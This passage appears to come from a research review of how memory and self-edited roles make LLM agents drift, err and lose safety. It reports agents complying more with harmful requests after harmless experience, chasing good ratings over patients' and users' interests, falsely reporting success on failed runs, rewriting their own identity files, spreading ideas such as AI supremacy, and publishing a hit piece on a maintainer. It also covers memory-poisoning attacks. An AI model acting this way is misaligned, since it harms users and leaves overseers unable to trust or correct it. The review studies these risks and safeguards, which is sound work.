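For each task, the researchers measured how closely the request resembled a retrieved one and how closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. With EHRAgent, they compared the questions by cosine similarity and the code with a plagiarism detector. With AgentDriver, they compared two paths, $v_1$ and $v_2$, with this formula:

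$$\text{output similarity} = \exp\left(-\lVert v_1 - v_2 \rVert^2\right)$$

Identical paths score 1, paths at a distance of 0.5 score 0.78, and paths at a distance of 2 score 0.02. The main text describes a comparison with the retrieved path, but the appendix describes one with the correct path, which would measure accuracy rather than copying. The plagiarism score is therefore clearer evidence.

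As the stores grew, the agents found records that better matched their tasks, and their outputs became more similar to the stored ones. This alone doesn't prove copying, because similar questions often have similar correct answers. The experiments that changed the quality of the records provide stronger evidence of copying.

Xiong and colleagues added random errors to AgentDriver's starting records. The agent's performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks, even when it added no new records.

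### Checking solutions before storing them

The researchers then compared four rules for adding records. Under the loose check, a language model decided whether a solution was good enough. For EHRAgent, the loose check was only the agent's own signal that it had finished the task. The strict check compared the output with the correct answer, as a stand-in for a careful human reviewer. The table shows the percentage of successful tasks, with the final number of records in brackets.

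| Rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.89 (100) | 40.53 (180) | 60.25 (100) |
| Add everything | 13.04 (2,411) | 32.48 (2,125) | 60.00 (1,300) |
| Loose check | 31.35 (1,881) | 37.03 (1,161) | 60.67 (1,083) |
| Strict check | 38.86 (1,012) | 50.94 (1,178) | 63.33 (860) |

Storing everything, as DecentMem does with its new candidates, made EHRAgent and AgentDriver perform worse than storing nothing. The strict check gave the best results for all three agents, though the differences for CIC-IoT Agent were small.

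Even a poor filter can be much better than none. Under the loose check, EHRAgent added about 1,780 records but answered only about 750 questions correctly, so at least 1,000 of the new records must have been wrong. Its accuracy was still more than twice as high as with no filter, probably because good records lead to more correct answers, which then become good records. But for AgentDriver, the loose check worked less well than adding no records, because its starting records already contained correct paths.

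To measure how much stored errors hurt performance, Xiong and colleagues compared AgentDriver with a version that retrieved the same cases but had correct paths in place of the stored ones. The original agent did worse than this error-free version from the start. The gap widened when the original agent stored everything or used the loose check. With the strict check, the gap narrowed, and the original agent slightly overtook the error-free version after about 2,000 tasks.

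If errors compound, the gap should widen, but it could also widen because the agent's own records gradually replace the correct starting records in its searches. The experiment shows that wrong records do harm, but not how much of the harm comes from errors copied repeatedly from record to record.

### Deleting records that lead to poor results

Xiong and colleagues also tested two deletion rules. One removes records that agents rarely use. EHRAgent, for example, dropped any record it had not retrieved in the last 200 tasks. This rule resembles ChatDev's pruning and mainly reduces clutter.

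The other rule looks at what happened when an agent used the record. If the record has contributed to $n$ tasks with scores $\Phi_1, \dots, \Phi_n$, the system deletes it when:

$$n \ge 5 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \Phi_m \le \beta$$

EHRAgent used a threshold $\beta$ of 0.7 with the strict check. If the record that returns 0 for an empty list contributed to five tasks and only two succeeded, its average would be 0.4, so the system would delete it.

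These are the results with the strict check, again with the number of records in brackets:

| Deletion rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.89 (1,012) | 50.94 (1,178) | 63.33 (860) |
| Rarely used | 39.04 (302) | 50.94 (467) | 61.83 (148) |
| Poor results | 42.65 (784) | 51.81 (846) | 67.67 (755) |
| Both rules | 42.88 (248) | 49.81 (323) | 63.50 (82) |

The system evidently deleted records that failed at least one of the two tests, because the combined rule left fewer records than either rule alone. The printed formula for combining the rules would instead delete only records that fail both tests.

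Deleting records with poor results helped all three agents. The strict check had already kept most wrong answers out, so much of the gain must come from removing correct but unhelpful examples. Xiong and colleagues found that the deleted records often came from requests similar to the new task, yet the agent's output did not resemble the outputs in those records, a pattern they call misaligned experience replay.

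Deletion also depends on reliable scoring. When the loose check supplied the scores, deleting records with poor results lowered CIC-IoT Agent's accuracy from 60.67% to 53.08% and AgentDriver's from 37.04% to 34.02%.

Wrong records are hard to find by inspection because they can look sound. *MemDoctor* (2026) introduced distorted values into the memories of agents holding long dialogues. By the end, 80% of the distortions remained, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the distorted record. Without feedback, a model looking for the cause found nothing wrong in two-thirds of these cases.

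### Lessons that outlive their source

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, distinguish two ways in which an error can persist. In error propagation, an agent retrieves a wrong record or lesson and acts on it. In error reproduction, the error also finds its way into a new lesson:

$$\text{old lesson} \rightarrow \text{new trajectory} \rightarrow \text{new lesson}$$

Suppose the team stores the lesson "return 0 for an empty list". The coder follows it in several programs, and a model later reads those programs and writes a similar lesson. Deleting the original lesson then leaves the programs and the new lesson in place.

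To look for this pattern, Wang and colleagues flagged a stored lesson if agents that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than agents that didn't. For each new lesson, they then traced which earlier lessons had been in the prompt when agents produced the records it was based on. In most of the six settings, lessons that traced back to a flagged one were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest difference was 55 percentage points.

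This is only a correlation, and hard tasks could make both the old and new lessons look harmful. The researchers don't report how many lessons were in each group or give a usable measure of uncertainty.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* provides more direct evidence that old lessons can distort new ones. In one experiment, GPT-5.4 started with 19 abstract puzzles it could already solve without memory. The system gave it the correct solutions and updated its lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it wrote lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19.

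The researchers then changed how the model could update its lessons on a longer stream of puzzles:

| What the system stores | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Lessons that the model edits after each update | 43.2% |
| Lessons that it can only add to, with earlier lessons visible | 50.0% |
| Lessons that it can add or delete but not edit | 64.0% |
| Lessons that it can only add to, with earlier lessons hidden | 70.0% |
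| Solved puzzles, with no lessons | 76.6% |

Hiding the earlier lessons while the model wrote new ones raised accuracy by 20 points. Old lessons affect new ones more directly here than in the process Wang and colleagues describe, because the model reads the old lessons themselves instead of learning from work they influenced. Still, the result shows that lessons can make later lessons worse even when the solutions they are drawn from are correct.

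Stronger models were also affected. When coding agents had full control of their own memory, all four backbone models first improved and then declined. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and fell to 68% after 400 steps.

### Keeping records and discarding lessons

Wang and colleagues propose a design called anti-persistence. It stores what happened in each task and whether the agent succeeded, but no lessons. For each new task, the system retrieves similar records and either shows them to the agent unchanged or has a model turn them into useful actions, a general plan or warnings about past failures. It discards this guidance when the task ends.

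The system chooses an option $\mu$ by looking at up to ten similar past tasks and calculating:

$$U(\mu) = \hat{r}(\mu) + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n_\mu}}$$

$N$ is the number of similar tasks, and $n_\mu$ is the number that used option $\mu$. The average reward, $\hat{r}(\mu)$, gives more weight to closer and more recent tasks. A success earns 1, minus 0.05 if the option required an extra model call. Suppose that, among ten similar tasks, the system used warnings twice with an average reward of 0.65, and a general plan four times with an average of 0.80. Warnings score 1.19 and the plan scores 1.18 because the system has tried warnings less often, so it chooses warnings.

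The researchers tested three open models on household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and simple science experiments (ScienceWorld). After ten rounds of learning, they froze the memory and used separate test tasks. The averages over all nine combinations were:

| What the system keeps | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Records and lessons | 49.3% |
| Records | 53.5% |
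| Records, with temporary guidance (anti-persistence) | 59.9% |

Agents did better on average with every kind of memory than with none. But they did worse with records and lessons together than with records alone. The anti-persistence design did best, using about as many model calls per task as the others.

A more direct comparison used the same method for writing guidance and changed only whether the system stored it afterwards:

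| Model and benchmark | Stored | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Discarding the guidance helped in every case and helped the weaker model most. The experiment doesn't show whether the stored guidance did harm by misleading agents directly, taking up space in the prompt or influencing later guidance. Anti-persistence doesn't remove every error, because the programs that return 0 would still be in the store and a model could draw the same bad lesson from them again.

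Correct lessons can still help. In a small test on 30 app-based tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 23% without lessons, 40% with correct ones and 20% with incorrect ones. Correct lessons helped it solve about five more tasks, while incorrect ones led it to solve only about one fewer.

Vetting lessons before storing them had mixed results. In a system that stored lessons, success on WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0% when GPT-5.5 vetted each new lesson. But adding the vetted lessons to anti-persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

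Raw records are also useful because they can contradict a mistake. In *MemDoctor*, a distorted record raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 when other records or saved images supported the correct answer.

### Good records that mislead

A correct record can still cause a failure. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents records of successful household tasks from ALFWorld. The records came from an older version of the task interface, so some of the recorded commands no longer matched what the agents had to type.

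| What the agent received | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| No records | 72.4% | 87.3% |
| Full successful records | 20.1% | 69.4% |
| Full records with updated commands | 82.1% | 88.1% |
| Adapted records | 81.3% | 93.3% |

Updating 19 of 877 lines raised the smaller model's success rate from 20.1% to 82.1%. Shortening the records without updating them raised it only to 23.1%, so the problem was mostly the outdated commands, not the amount of text.

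The adapted records came from a program called MATE. It removes old instructions, extracts each action with the situation before and after it, replaces outdated commands using a fixed list, and trims the result to fit a limit. The adapted records used only about a tenth as much text as the full records, but MATE can't repair a command that isn't on its list.

Full records did better than adapted ones in some other tests. When the smaller model used fresh ALFWorld records that matched the current interface, it solved 79.9% of the tasks with full records and 76.9% with MATE's adapted records. On travel planning, the larger model produced acceptable plans 11.3% of the time with full records and 6.4% with MATE. These results favour keeping the original record and adapting a copy when a task requires it.

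An agent's own experience can also go out of date. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) let agents complete a task with a simulated calendar, task list or mail program, then changed one detail without announcing it. For example, they renamed the calendar's "attendees" field to "guests". The agent often kept using the old name, even when the current tool definition listed the new one. The calendar accepted the request, ignored the unknown field and saved an event with no participants.

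When the documentation didn't explain what a value meant, agents succeeded in 63% of tasks without experience, 100% with current experience, and 23% with outdated experience. In a test with complete documentation, success with outdated experience fell from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten, and the agents had largely stopped looking things up.

They also reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation. A memory system that accepted such reports, as EHRAgent's loose check did, would save nearly all of these failures as successes.

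Xu and colleagues tried several remedies:

| Addition to the new task | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 23% |
| Instruction to read the documentation | 99% | 25% |
| Instruction to check the saved result | 91% | 69% |

With complete documentation, a notice that the service had changed raised success only to 50%. Checking the saved result was the most reliable remedy, but it took more than twice as many model calls as agents with current experience used.

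Agents can also draw false lessons from coincidences. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) found that memory improved agents' reasoning but made them more likely to act on misleading correlations in their records. For instance, if every recorded crash happened in a program with a graphical window, the coder might start to avoid windows even though they hadn't caused the crashes.

### What a shared store might change

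The experiments by Xiong, Wang, Li, Xu and their colleagues all used single agents, so applying the results to teams requires inference. A shared store would probably spread mistakes faster, because it spreads all experience faster. In *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026), ten agents with shared memory reached a 62% success rate after 50 questions each, while a single agent needed 500 questions.

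Sharing could also weaken the team's checks, because a tester that retrieves the same record as the coder may accept the 0 as correct. None of these studies tested this directly.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, tested how the quality of records affects a shared store. Their agents navigated websites for different users, with either private records alone or both private and shared records. When the researchers replaced correct human demonstrations with the agents' own attempts, the share of correct steps fell by 5.90 percentage points with sharing and by 1.53 without it. But the shared records usually came from the same website as the new task, while the private ones came from other websites, so the larger loss may be due to the records' relevance rather than sharing itself.

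Hu and colleagues also found that strict checking can lower performance. When agents started with no records and kept private stores, raising the required share of correct steps from 50% to 99.9% lowered performance by about 2.6 points. The threshold had less effect when agents shared a store, but they still did best at an intermediate setting. Too strict a check can leave agents with little to learn from, especially at the start.

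There is some evidence that one agent's habits can pass to another through a memory store. Liu (2026), in *Memory Contagion*, filled a store with answers chosen by an evaluator that favoured length. A second agent that read them began to write longer answers. This happened with an older DeepSeek model but not with a newer one or Claude Sonnet 4.6. A preference for citing authorities didn't spread in any of 15 controlled runs, so transfer depends on the model and the habit.

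A shared store might make mistakes easier to remove. Under the rule that deletes a record after at least five uses with poor results, the whole team's failures would count towards the same record. If the coder and tester had separate copies, each would need its own five uses before the system could delete it.

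## How accumulated memory changes safety, goals and roles

A memory store can change an agent even when every record in it is correct. For example, a long list of completed tasks can make an agent more likely to carry out a harmful request it would once have refused. Researchers call it drift when stored knowledge, a role or behaviour gradually moves away from what was true or intended. Drift can be harder to repair than a wrong record because there may be no single record to delete.

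### Facts, procedures, goals and roles

Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, distinguish semantic drift, in which stored knowledge becomes less accurate, from procedural drift, in which an agent settles into poor ways of working. They put changes of goal and role into one further category, but the two can happen separately:

| What drifts | Example in the software team |
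|---|---|
| Facts | "The library may drop support for old files next year" turns into "The library has dropped support for old files" |
| Procedures | The coder stores a long workaround for a broken test tool and keeps using it after someone repairs the tool |
| Goals | The team notices that customers approve short programs quickly, and starts leaving out checks to win approval |
| Roles | The tester picks up the coder's habits, suggests new features and tries fewer unusual inputs |

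Isabella, an agent in Smallville, developed an interest in English literature that looks like role drift, but nobody had recorded her original interests for comparison. A profile can also drift by gaining rules that sound admirable. In pilot runs of MicroVerse, which kept each agent's original identity for comparison, Ng and colleagues counted 111 moral boundaries that agents had added to their profiles, 27 of them about self-deception.

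### How a mild preference becomes a strong one

Lam and colleagues illustrate semantic drift with a user who says "I like mild spicy food". A model summarises this as "likes spicy food", a later summary based on that one changes it to "loves very spicy food", and the agent then recommends ghost pepper wings. Each summary looks fair compared with the text before it, so the error appears only when someone compares the last version with the user's own words.

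They propose measuring this kind of drift by comparing the current memory $M_T$ with a true record $\mathcal{K}$:

$$\delta = 1 - \cos\big(E(M_T),\, E(\mathcal{K})\big)$$

Here $E$ is an embedding model, so $\delta$ is 0 when the embeddings of the two texts point in the same direction. The measure would probably miss the difference in the spicy food example. "Likes mild spicy food" and "loves very spicy food" concern the same subject in nearly the same words, so their vectors are likely to be close, even though the two statements lead to very different recommendations.

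The food example is invented, but *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) measured similar changes. As naturally generated memories went through repeated rounds of extraction and merging, more and more of them gave the wrong time for an event or presented a plan as something that had already happened. Answering a question from a distorted memory instead of a correct one raised a model's failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model. Removing the memory raised failures by 93 to 99.5 points on questions that needed it, so a distorted memory was almost as bad as none.

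A fact can also disappear without being reworded. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) follows one line about a user's favourite skincare brand through a summary that a model rewrote after every session. In session 8, the line was 40% of the way through a 340-word summary. By session 30, the summary had grown to 1,255 words and the line was 93% of the way through. Each of the next five rewrites exceeded the word limit, so the program cut between 159 and 630 words from the end. The brand was gone by session 35, and at session 50 the summary mentioned skincare only in connection with the user's niece.

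Keeping the original text protects against both problems, because the system can go back to it. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors will grow faster than the number of rewrites when a system discards its sources, since each mistake also affects what the system retrieves for the next summary. If the system keeps its sources, errors should stay roughly level.

### Fewer refusals after three rounds of coding

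In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether experience can weaken an agent's safety training without changing its weights. They used SE-Agent, a coding agent that writes down strategies from its past attempts and consults them later, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent spent three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs. The researchers gave it requests for harmful code from the RedCode-Gen benchmark before and after those rounds.

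| | Before | After three rounds | After, with a caution about memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused the request | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Produced working harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

After three rounds, the agent tried to help and failed in about a quarter of the attempts, which fall into neither row. The drop in refusals is therefore the better measure of how much its caution had weakened. Telling the agent that its memories were "for reference only" and that it must decide independently recovered about a quarter of the lost refusals (last column).

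In a second experiment, on goals, Shao and colleagues tested one agent at a time using the memory format of AgentNet, in which each agent keeps fragments of its own past tasks. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case contained a history of actions and the feedback they had earned, followed by a new request. The histories linked a shortcut to good ratings. In one medical case, reassuring the patient and suggesting deep breathing had earned good ratings. The new patient had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro again offered reassurance and deep breathing.

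Without the histories, none of the seven models gave an unsafe answer in any of the cases. With them, the models gave unsafe answers 71.8% of the time on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate and GPT-5 the lowest, but even GPT-5 chose the action with the better record over the interests of the user or the business it worked for in more than 60% of cases. The caution about memories lowered the average to 51.4%.

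The contrast with zero is strong evidence that the histories caused the behaviour. But the researchers wrote a misleading pattern into those histories, so 71.8% is not an estimate of how often an agent would form such a pattern by itself.

The researchers also let one agent build its own history. A customer-service agent on Qwen2.5-72B dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds, and they gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn ratings. Drift can evidently follow from a single event rather than build up over months. The timing could easily differ in a repeat, though, because each test had only ten requests and only one run is reported.

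Reorganising a team can have a similar effect without any stored experience. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, which searches for better ways to arrange a workflow's steps, to improve scores on HumanEval's programming problems. The winning workflow generated three answers and picked one. On the harmful requests, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and harmful successes rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The selection step favoured detailed answers, which are often more dangerous when the request is harmful. A held-out gate that checks only task scores, like AGORA's, would have accepted this change.

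### Harmless experience and harmful requests

The coding experiment left open whether the agent's experience weakened its caution or any longer prompt would have done so. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) addressed this question in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents first gathered experience only from harmless tasks, on simulated websites or in simulated homes. They then received harmful requests with three of those experiences in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the agents carried out before and after they had a fixed memory of harmless tasks. BrowserART and Agent-SafetyBench test web agents, and SafeAgentBench tests household agents.

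| Backbone model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
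| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

All 21 comparisons showed a rise, which would be very unlikely by chance. The average rise was about 12 percentage points on BrowserART, 8 on SafeAgentBench and 3 on Agent-SafetyBench. Some individual rises were small. The BrowserART scores are all whole numbers, which suggests that the test has 100 requests, so Claude's rise there would be about six requests.

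To rule out the length of the prompt, Zhao and colleagues removed the experiences and added the same amount of text to the agent's general instructions. This test used agents that kept updating their memory as they worked. These are the averages over the five models they tried:

| Benchmark | Before | With experience | With longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserART | 41.2 | 53.4 | 42.6 |
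| SafeAgentBench | 23.3 | 29.9 | 22.7 |

Length alone made almost no difference, so the content of the experiences must matter. Retrieving more experiences also made GPT-4o less safe, even though each one was harmless.

The researchers think this happens because the experiences show an agent how to get things done, such as how to open, move, fill in and submit things, but never when to stop. In cases where an agent's response had turned from safe to unsafe, they most often blamed these general procedures, or steps like lighting a flame that are harmless in one setting and dangerous in another.

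A third cause was that the examples taught some agents the correct format for commands. These agents had previously failed at harmful tasks only because they used the wrong format. Such cases made up 39% of Claude's safety failures in the household test, but no more than 17% of any model's on BrowserART. Part of the measured loss of safety is therefore a gain in skill, which is less troubling in one respect, though a more capable agent can also do more harm unless it refuses.

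Agents that kept learning carried out a larger share of harmful requests early on, and that share didn't return to its starting level with any of the seven models. Safety declined further in longer runs of more than 800 steps.

In a more realistic test, the agents were also given 50 harmful tasks while they were learning. When their memory kept only the cases in which they had carried out the harmful task, safety got worse. When it kept refusals, with or without those cases, safety mostly held, but GPT-4o completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it had learned to refuse too readily.

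Zhao and colleagues tested single agents, but their result matters for teams because many team memories keep only successes. LEGOMem, for example, stores plans from successful office tasks. A refusal rarely counts as a success, so such a memory would fill up with examples of agents complying with requests.

### The simulated figures in "Agent Drift"

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports the largest effects for teams. Task success falls from 87.3% to 50.6% as agents drift, and three countermeasures together cut drift by 81.5%.

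These figures all come from a simulation, not a running system. Rath simulated 847 workflows in business administration, finance and compliance, with agents that had the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and Claude models. The simulation's own settings determined which answers counted as correct. In the results and conclusion, Rath describes the fall in task success as projected, although the discussion sometimes refers to "our data" from financial services and to 18-month observation windows. The figures follow from the simulation's assumptions and are not evidence of how often real teams drift or how well the countermeasures would work.

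Rath's more useful contribution is a list of things to monitor. The Agent Stability Index compares a team's recent work with its first 20 interactions:

$$\text{ASI} = 0.30\,C + 0.25\,T + 0.25\,I + 0.20\,B$$

$C$ covers the consistency of answers and reasoning, $T$ the use of tools, $I$ coordination between agents and $B$ limits on behaviour, such as the length of answers and the number of times a person has to step in. Each is an average of three measures between 0 and 1. One coordination measure is how well an agent's identity predicts the kind of task it handles. It would fall if the tester started writing as much code as the coder, so it could reveal role drift that a task score would not show.

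The index has two problems. It treats every change as a loss of stability, so a team that learned to use a better tool would also score lower. Rath also uses a low index to define drifting teams, then reports that these teams need more human help and have more conflicts, even though the index already includes human help and agreement between agents.

### Deployed agents that edit their own identity

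Evidence from real use comes mostly from OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to a person's files, messages and online accounts. Each agent has a file called SOUL.md, which OpenClaw's documentation describes as the place for the agent's tone, opinions, boundaries and bluntness. The program adds the file's text to the prompt in normal sessions. According to *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), the agent updates its identity and memory files by itself as it learns, and its owner can also edit them. This is a form of role self-optimisation, but the agent's changes are not scored and don't have to pass a check before they take effect.

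In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 for *Agents of Chaos* and invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. The agents had email, a chat server and permission to change any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions. Bau Lab's *Memory Dashboard* (2026) counts 707 edits to text files by three of these agents in 335 sessions over 22 days, or about two edits per session. Of these, 71 were to MEMORY.md, the main file for long-term memory.

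These counts show that agents with permission to rewrite their files do so often, but not how many of the edits were to SOUL.md or how behaviour changed afterwards. The setup also let untrusted people talk to the agents, which OpenClaw's security advice warns against.

A public incident in the same month shows why a history of edits matters. An OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun offered code to Matplotlib, a widely used charting library. After Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected the code, the agent published a hostile article about him. Shambaugh describes the incident in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent's anonymous operator later came forward. In a statement that the AI Incident Database reproduces, the operator denied ordering the attack or reading the article before the agent posted it.

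The operator also shared the agent's SOUL.md, which included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". According to a passage quoted on Hacker News, the operator couldn't say when some of these lines had appeared, and assumed that "configuration drift" had occurred after the agent joined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* adds that the operator had rotated between several models.

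The agent may have gradually rewritten its role to be more combative. But the operator had a reason to blame drift, and without a record of edits nobody can tell whether a person or the agent wrote those lines. There is also no comparison showing that the agent would have behaved better without them.

### Ideas that pass from agent to agent

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied one way other agents could change an agent's identity file. The paper uses "mind virus" to mean an idea or goal that leads an agent to pass it on. In one experiment, six agents shared a coding project, and one started with instructions to promote a belief. The researchers then checked whether the others had taken up the belief in their memory files.

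The belief that whales should be protected spread among agents on every model tested. In one run with Claude Haiku 4.5, the coding agents turned to a project for translating whale calls and recorded it in their memories. Harmful ideas, such as the supremacy of AI over people, spread less well. They took hold among agents on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 but not among those on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4.

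The second experiment passed an idea along a chain. Two agents talked briefly, the program cleared their context windows, and any agent that had saved the idea in its files met a new partner. What counted most was where the agent had saved it:

| Where the agent saved the idea | Passed it on | Failed to raise it properly | Partner didn't accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | 55% | 23% | 22% |
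| Another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Agents often overlooked the idea in their next session if it was stored in another file, whereas text in SOUL.md was in the prompt from the start. Being in the prompt from the start makes a role description effective, but it also makes unwanted changes to that description persist.

Many ideas changed as agents retold them, much as the food preference changed between summaries. One began as a statement about the rights of AI systems and became a custom of treating the next agent kindly. Others blended with the helpful tone of OpenClaw's standard SOUL.md. An idea could keep spreading just as well after it had lost most of its original content.

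A short warning in an agent's SOUL.md about self-spreading ideas stopped nearly all transmission of them. Warned agents sometimes persuaded their partners to clean up their own files. Agents with a task were also less likely to pass an idea on, mainly because the work distracted them.

Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited". They selected the ideas over many rounds for their ability to spread, so the experiments show what can happen between agents but not how often it happens unprompted.

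### False memories in one working group of agents

Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe records from a group of agents in regular use. At first, the group saved memories automatically. Three false entries in one memory file were plausible enough to remain until someone audited it. The group then labelled the file as unapproved instead of deleting it, and Cuadros and colleagues note that unapproved memory may still influence behaviour.

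Afterwards, the group adopted a procedure for its shared memory in which an agent proposes a record with evidence and a human operator approves or rejects it. Approved corrections replace earlier records but don't erase them, so people can see what the group used to believe. By late April 2026, the shared memory held 12 event records, 10 of them approved, and 8 approved principles.

In at least one case, the review found defects in a new version of the group's resource register and marked it as failed. A revised version passed, and both versions remain in the history.

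After the procedure was in place, an agent still invented an analysis of a source it hadn't read. The group recorded the incident and, in response, approved a principle that agents should abstain when they don't know. Cuadros and colleagues reasonably present this as learning from failure, but they don't report whether fabrications became rarer. We also can't tell from their records how many false memories the procedure missed, because nobody checked every memory.

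### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Lam and colleagues combine several safeguards in a design called SSGM, the Stability and Safety-Governed Memory framework. It places a checking layer between the agent and its memory. When the agent proposes a change $\Delta M$, the layer compares it with a set of protected facts, $M_{\text{core}}$, and rejects the change if the two contradict each other:

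$$\Delta M \wedge M_{\text{core}} \models \bot$$

If "the user likes only mild spice" is a protected fact, the check should reject "loves very spicy food". It would accept the lesson "return 0 for an empty list", which contradicts no protected fact. It could also reject a true update, such as a user's new address. Lam and colleagues leave open how to tell an update from drift.

When an agent reads from memory, SSGM checks where each record came from, whether the agent may see it and how fresh it is. Freshness fades with the time $\Delta\tau$ since the last successful retrieval:

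$$w = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{\Delta\tau}{\eta}\right)^{\kappa}\right)$$

With $\eta$ at 30 days and $\kappa$ at 1, a record's weight is 0.37 after 30 days and 0.14 after 60. This decay helps with outdated facts but seems risky for rules that agents seldom need. For example, a warning about deleting customer data that matters only twice a year might fade before it is needed again.

SSGM also keeps an unchangeable log of what happened and regularly corrects the working memory against it. If each rewrite adds an error of at most $\epsilon$, $T$ rewrites can add up to $T\epsilon$. Correcting the memory every $N$ rewrites limits the total to about $N\epsilon$. With an error of 0.001 per rewrite, 500 rewrites could produce a drift of 0.5, while a correction every 20 would keep it near 0.02. The proof assumes that each correction works, leaving only a small error that doesn't grow. In practice,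 a language model would probably do the correcting, and it could misread the log as it misread the conversation. Lam and colleagues did not build a system, and they present their claims as hypotheses to test.

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) examined rules for accepting records into a shared store. Some false claims still entered the store and reached a later answer, whether the rule required agreement between sources, consistency with existing records or an authoritative source. Whether a claim was accepted depended more on the form of its second source than on whether it was true. In the software team, if the tester repeated the coder's mistake, that could look like confirmation.

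The three false entries and the MJ Rathbun case suggest that provenance, a record of where each memory came from, helps people trace such mistakes. Removing what others have built on those mistakes is harder. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that deleting a shared memory should also remove every copy derived from it, and that researchers rarely test this.

*Layered Mutability* (2026) tested rollback directly in a small, preliminary experiment. It started with an agent whose self-description called for careful, qualified reasoning. It replaced this description with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, let the agent build up memories under it, and then restored the original. The agent kept giving decisive answers because it still had the memories. Restoring the tester's old role prompt may therefore achieve little if the tester's memory still holds months of hasty approvals.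 The result suggests that a system should roll back roles and memories together.

Designers can also prevent changes to the role text. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), the SOUL.md file tells the agent to update its memory files and, a few lines later, ends with an instruction not to modify SOUL.md itself. File permissions would enforce that rule without relying on the agent to obey it. Keeping the role text fixed still can't stop drift that comes through memory. The agents in Zhao and colleagues' experiments became less safe even though their instructions stayed the same throughout.

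Written cautions have the best experimental support so far. The warning in SOUL.md almost stopped ideas from spreading, and the reminder that memories are only for reference restored some of the lost refusals. The warning may have worked better because it names a specific threat that an agent can recognise, whereas harmless experience contains no obvious threat.

Attackers can also tamper with an agent's stored files. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, this raised the average success rate of attacks on an OpenClaw agent from 24.6% to between 64% and 74%. In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a detector mainly for such cases. For each memory an agent retrieves, their method removes the suspicious part, reruns the rest of the task and checks whether the agent's next action changes, whether an attack fails, whether a rule violation disappears and whether the task now succeeds. With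 five memories, this takes five extra runs at every step, which is too slow for everyday use. Pan and colleagues therefore do the reruns in advance and train a smaller model to predict the results, so it can flag a risky memory before the agent acts.

The detector reportedly identifies harmful memories accurately, but the harm in the tests came from planted, misleading records. If an agent has instead learned to obey from hundreds of harmless successes, removing any one of them would probably not change its behavior.

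## How memory and role changes are tested

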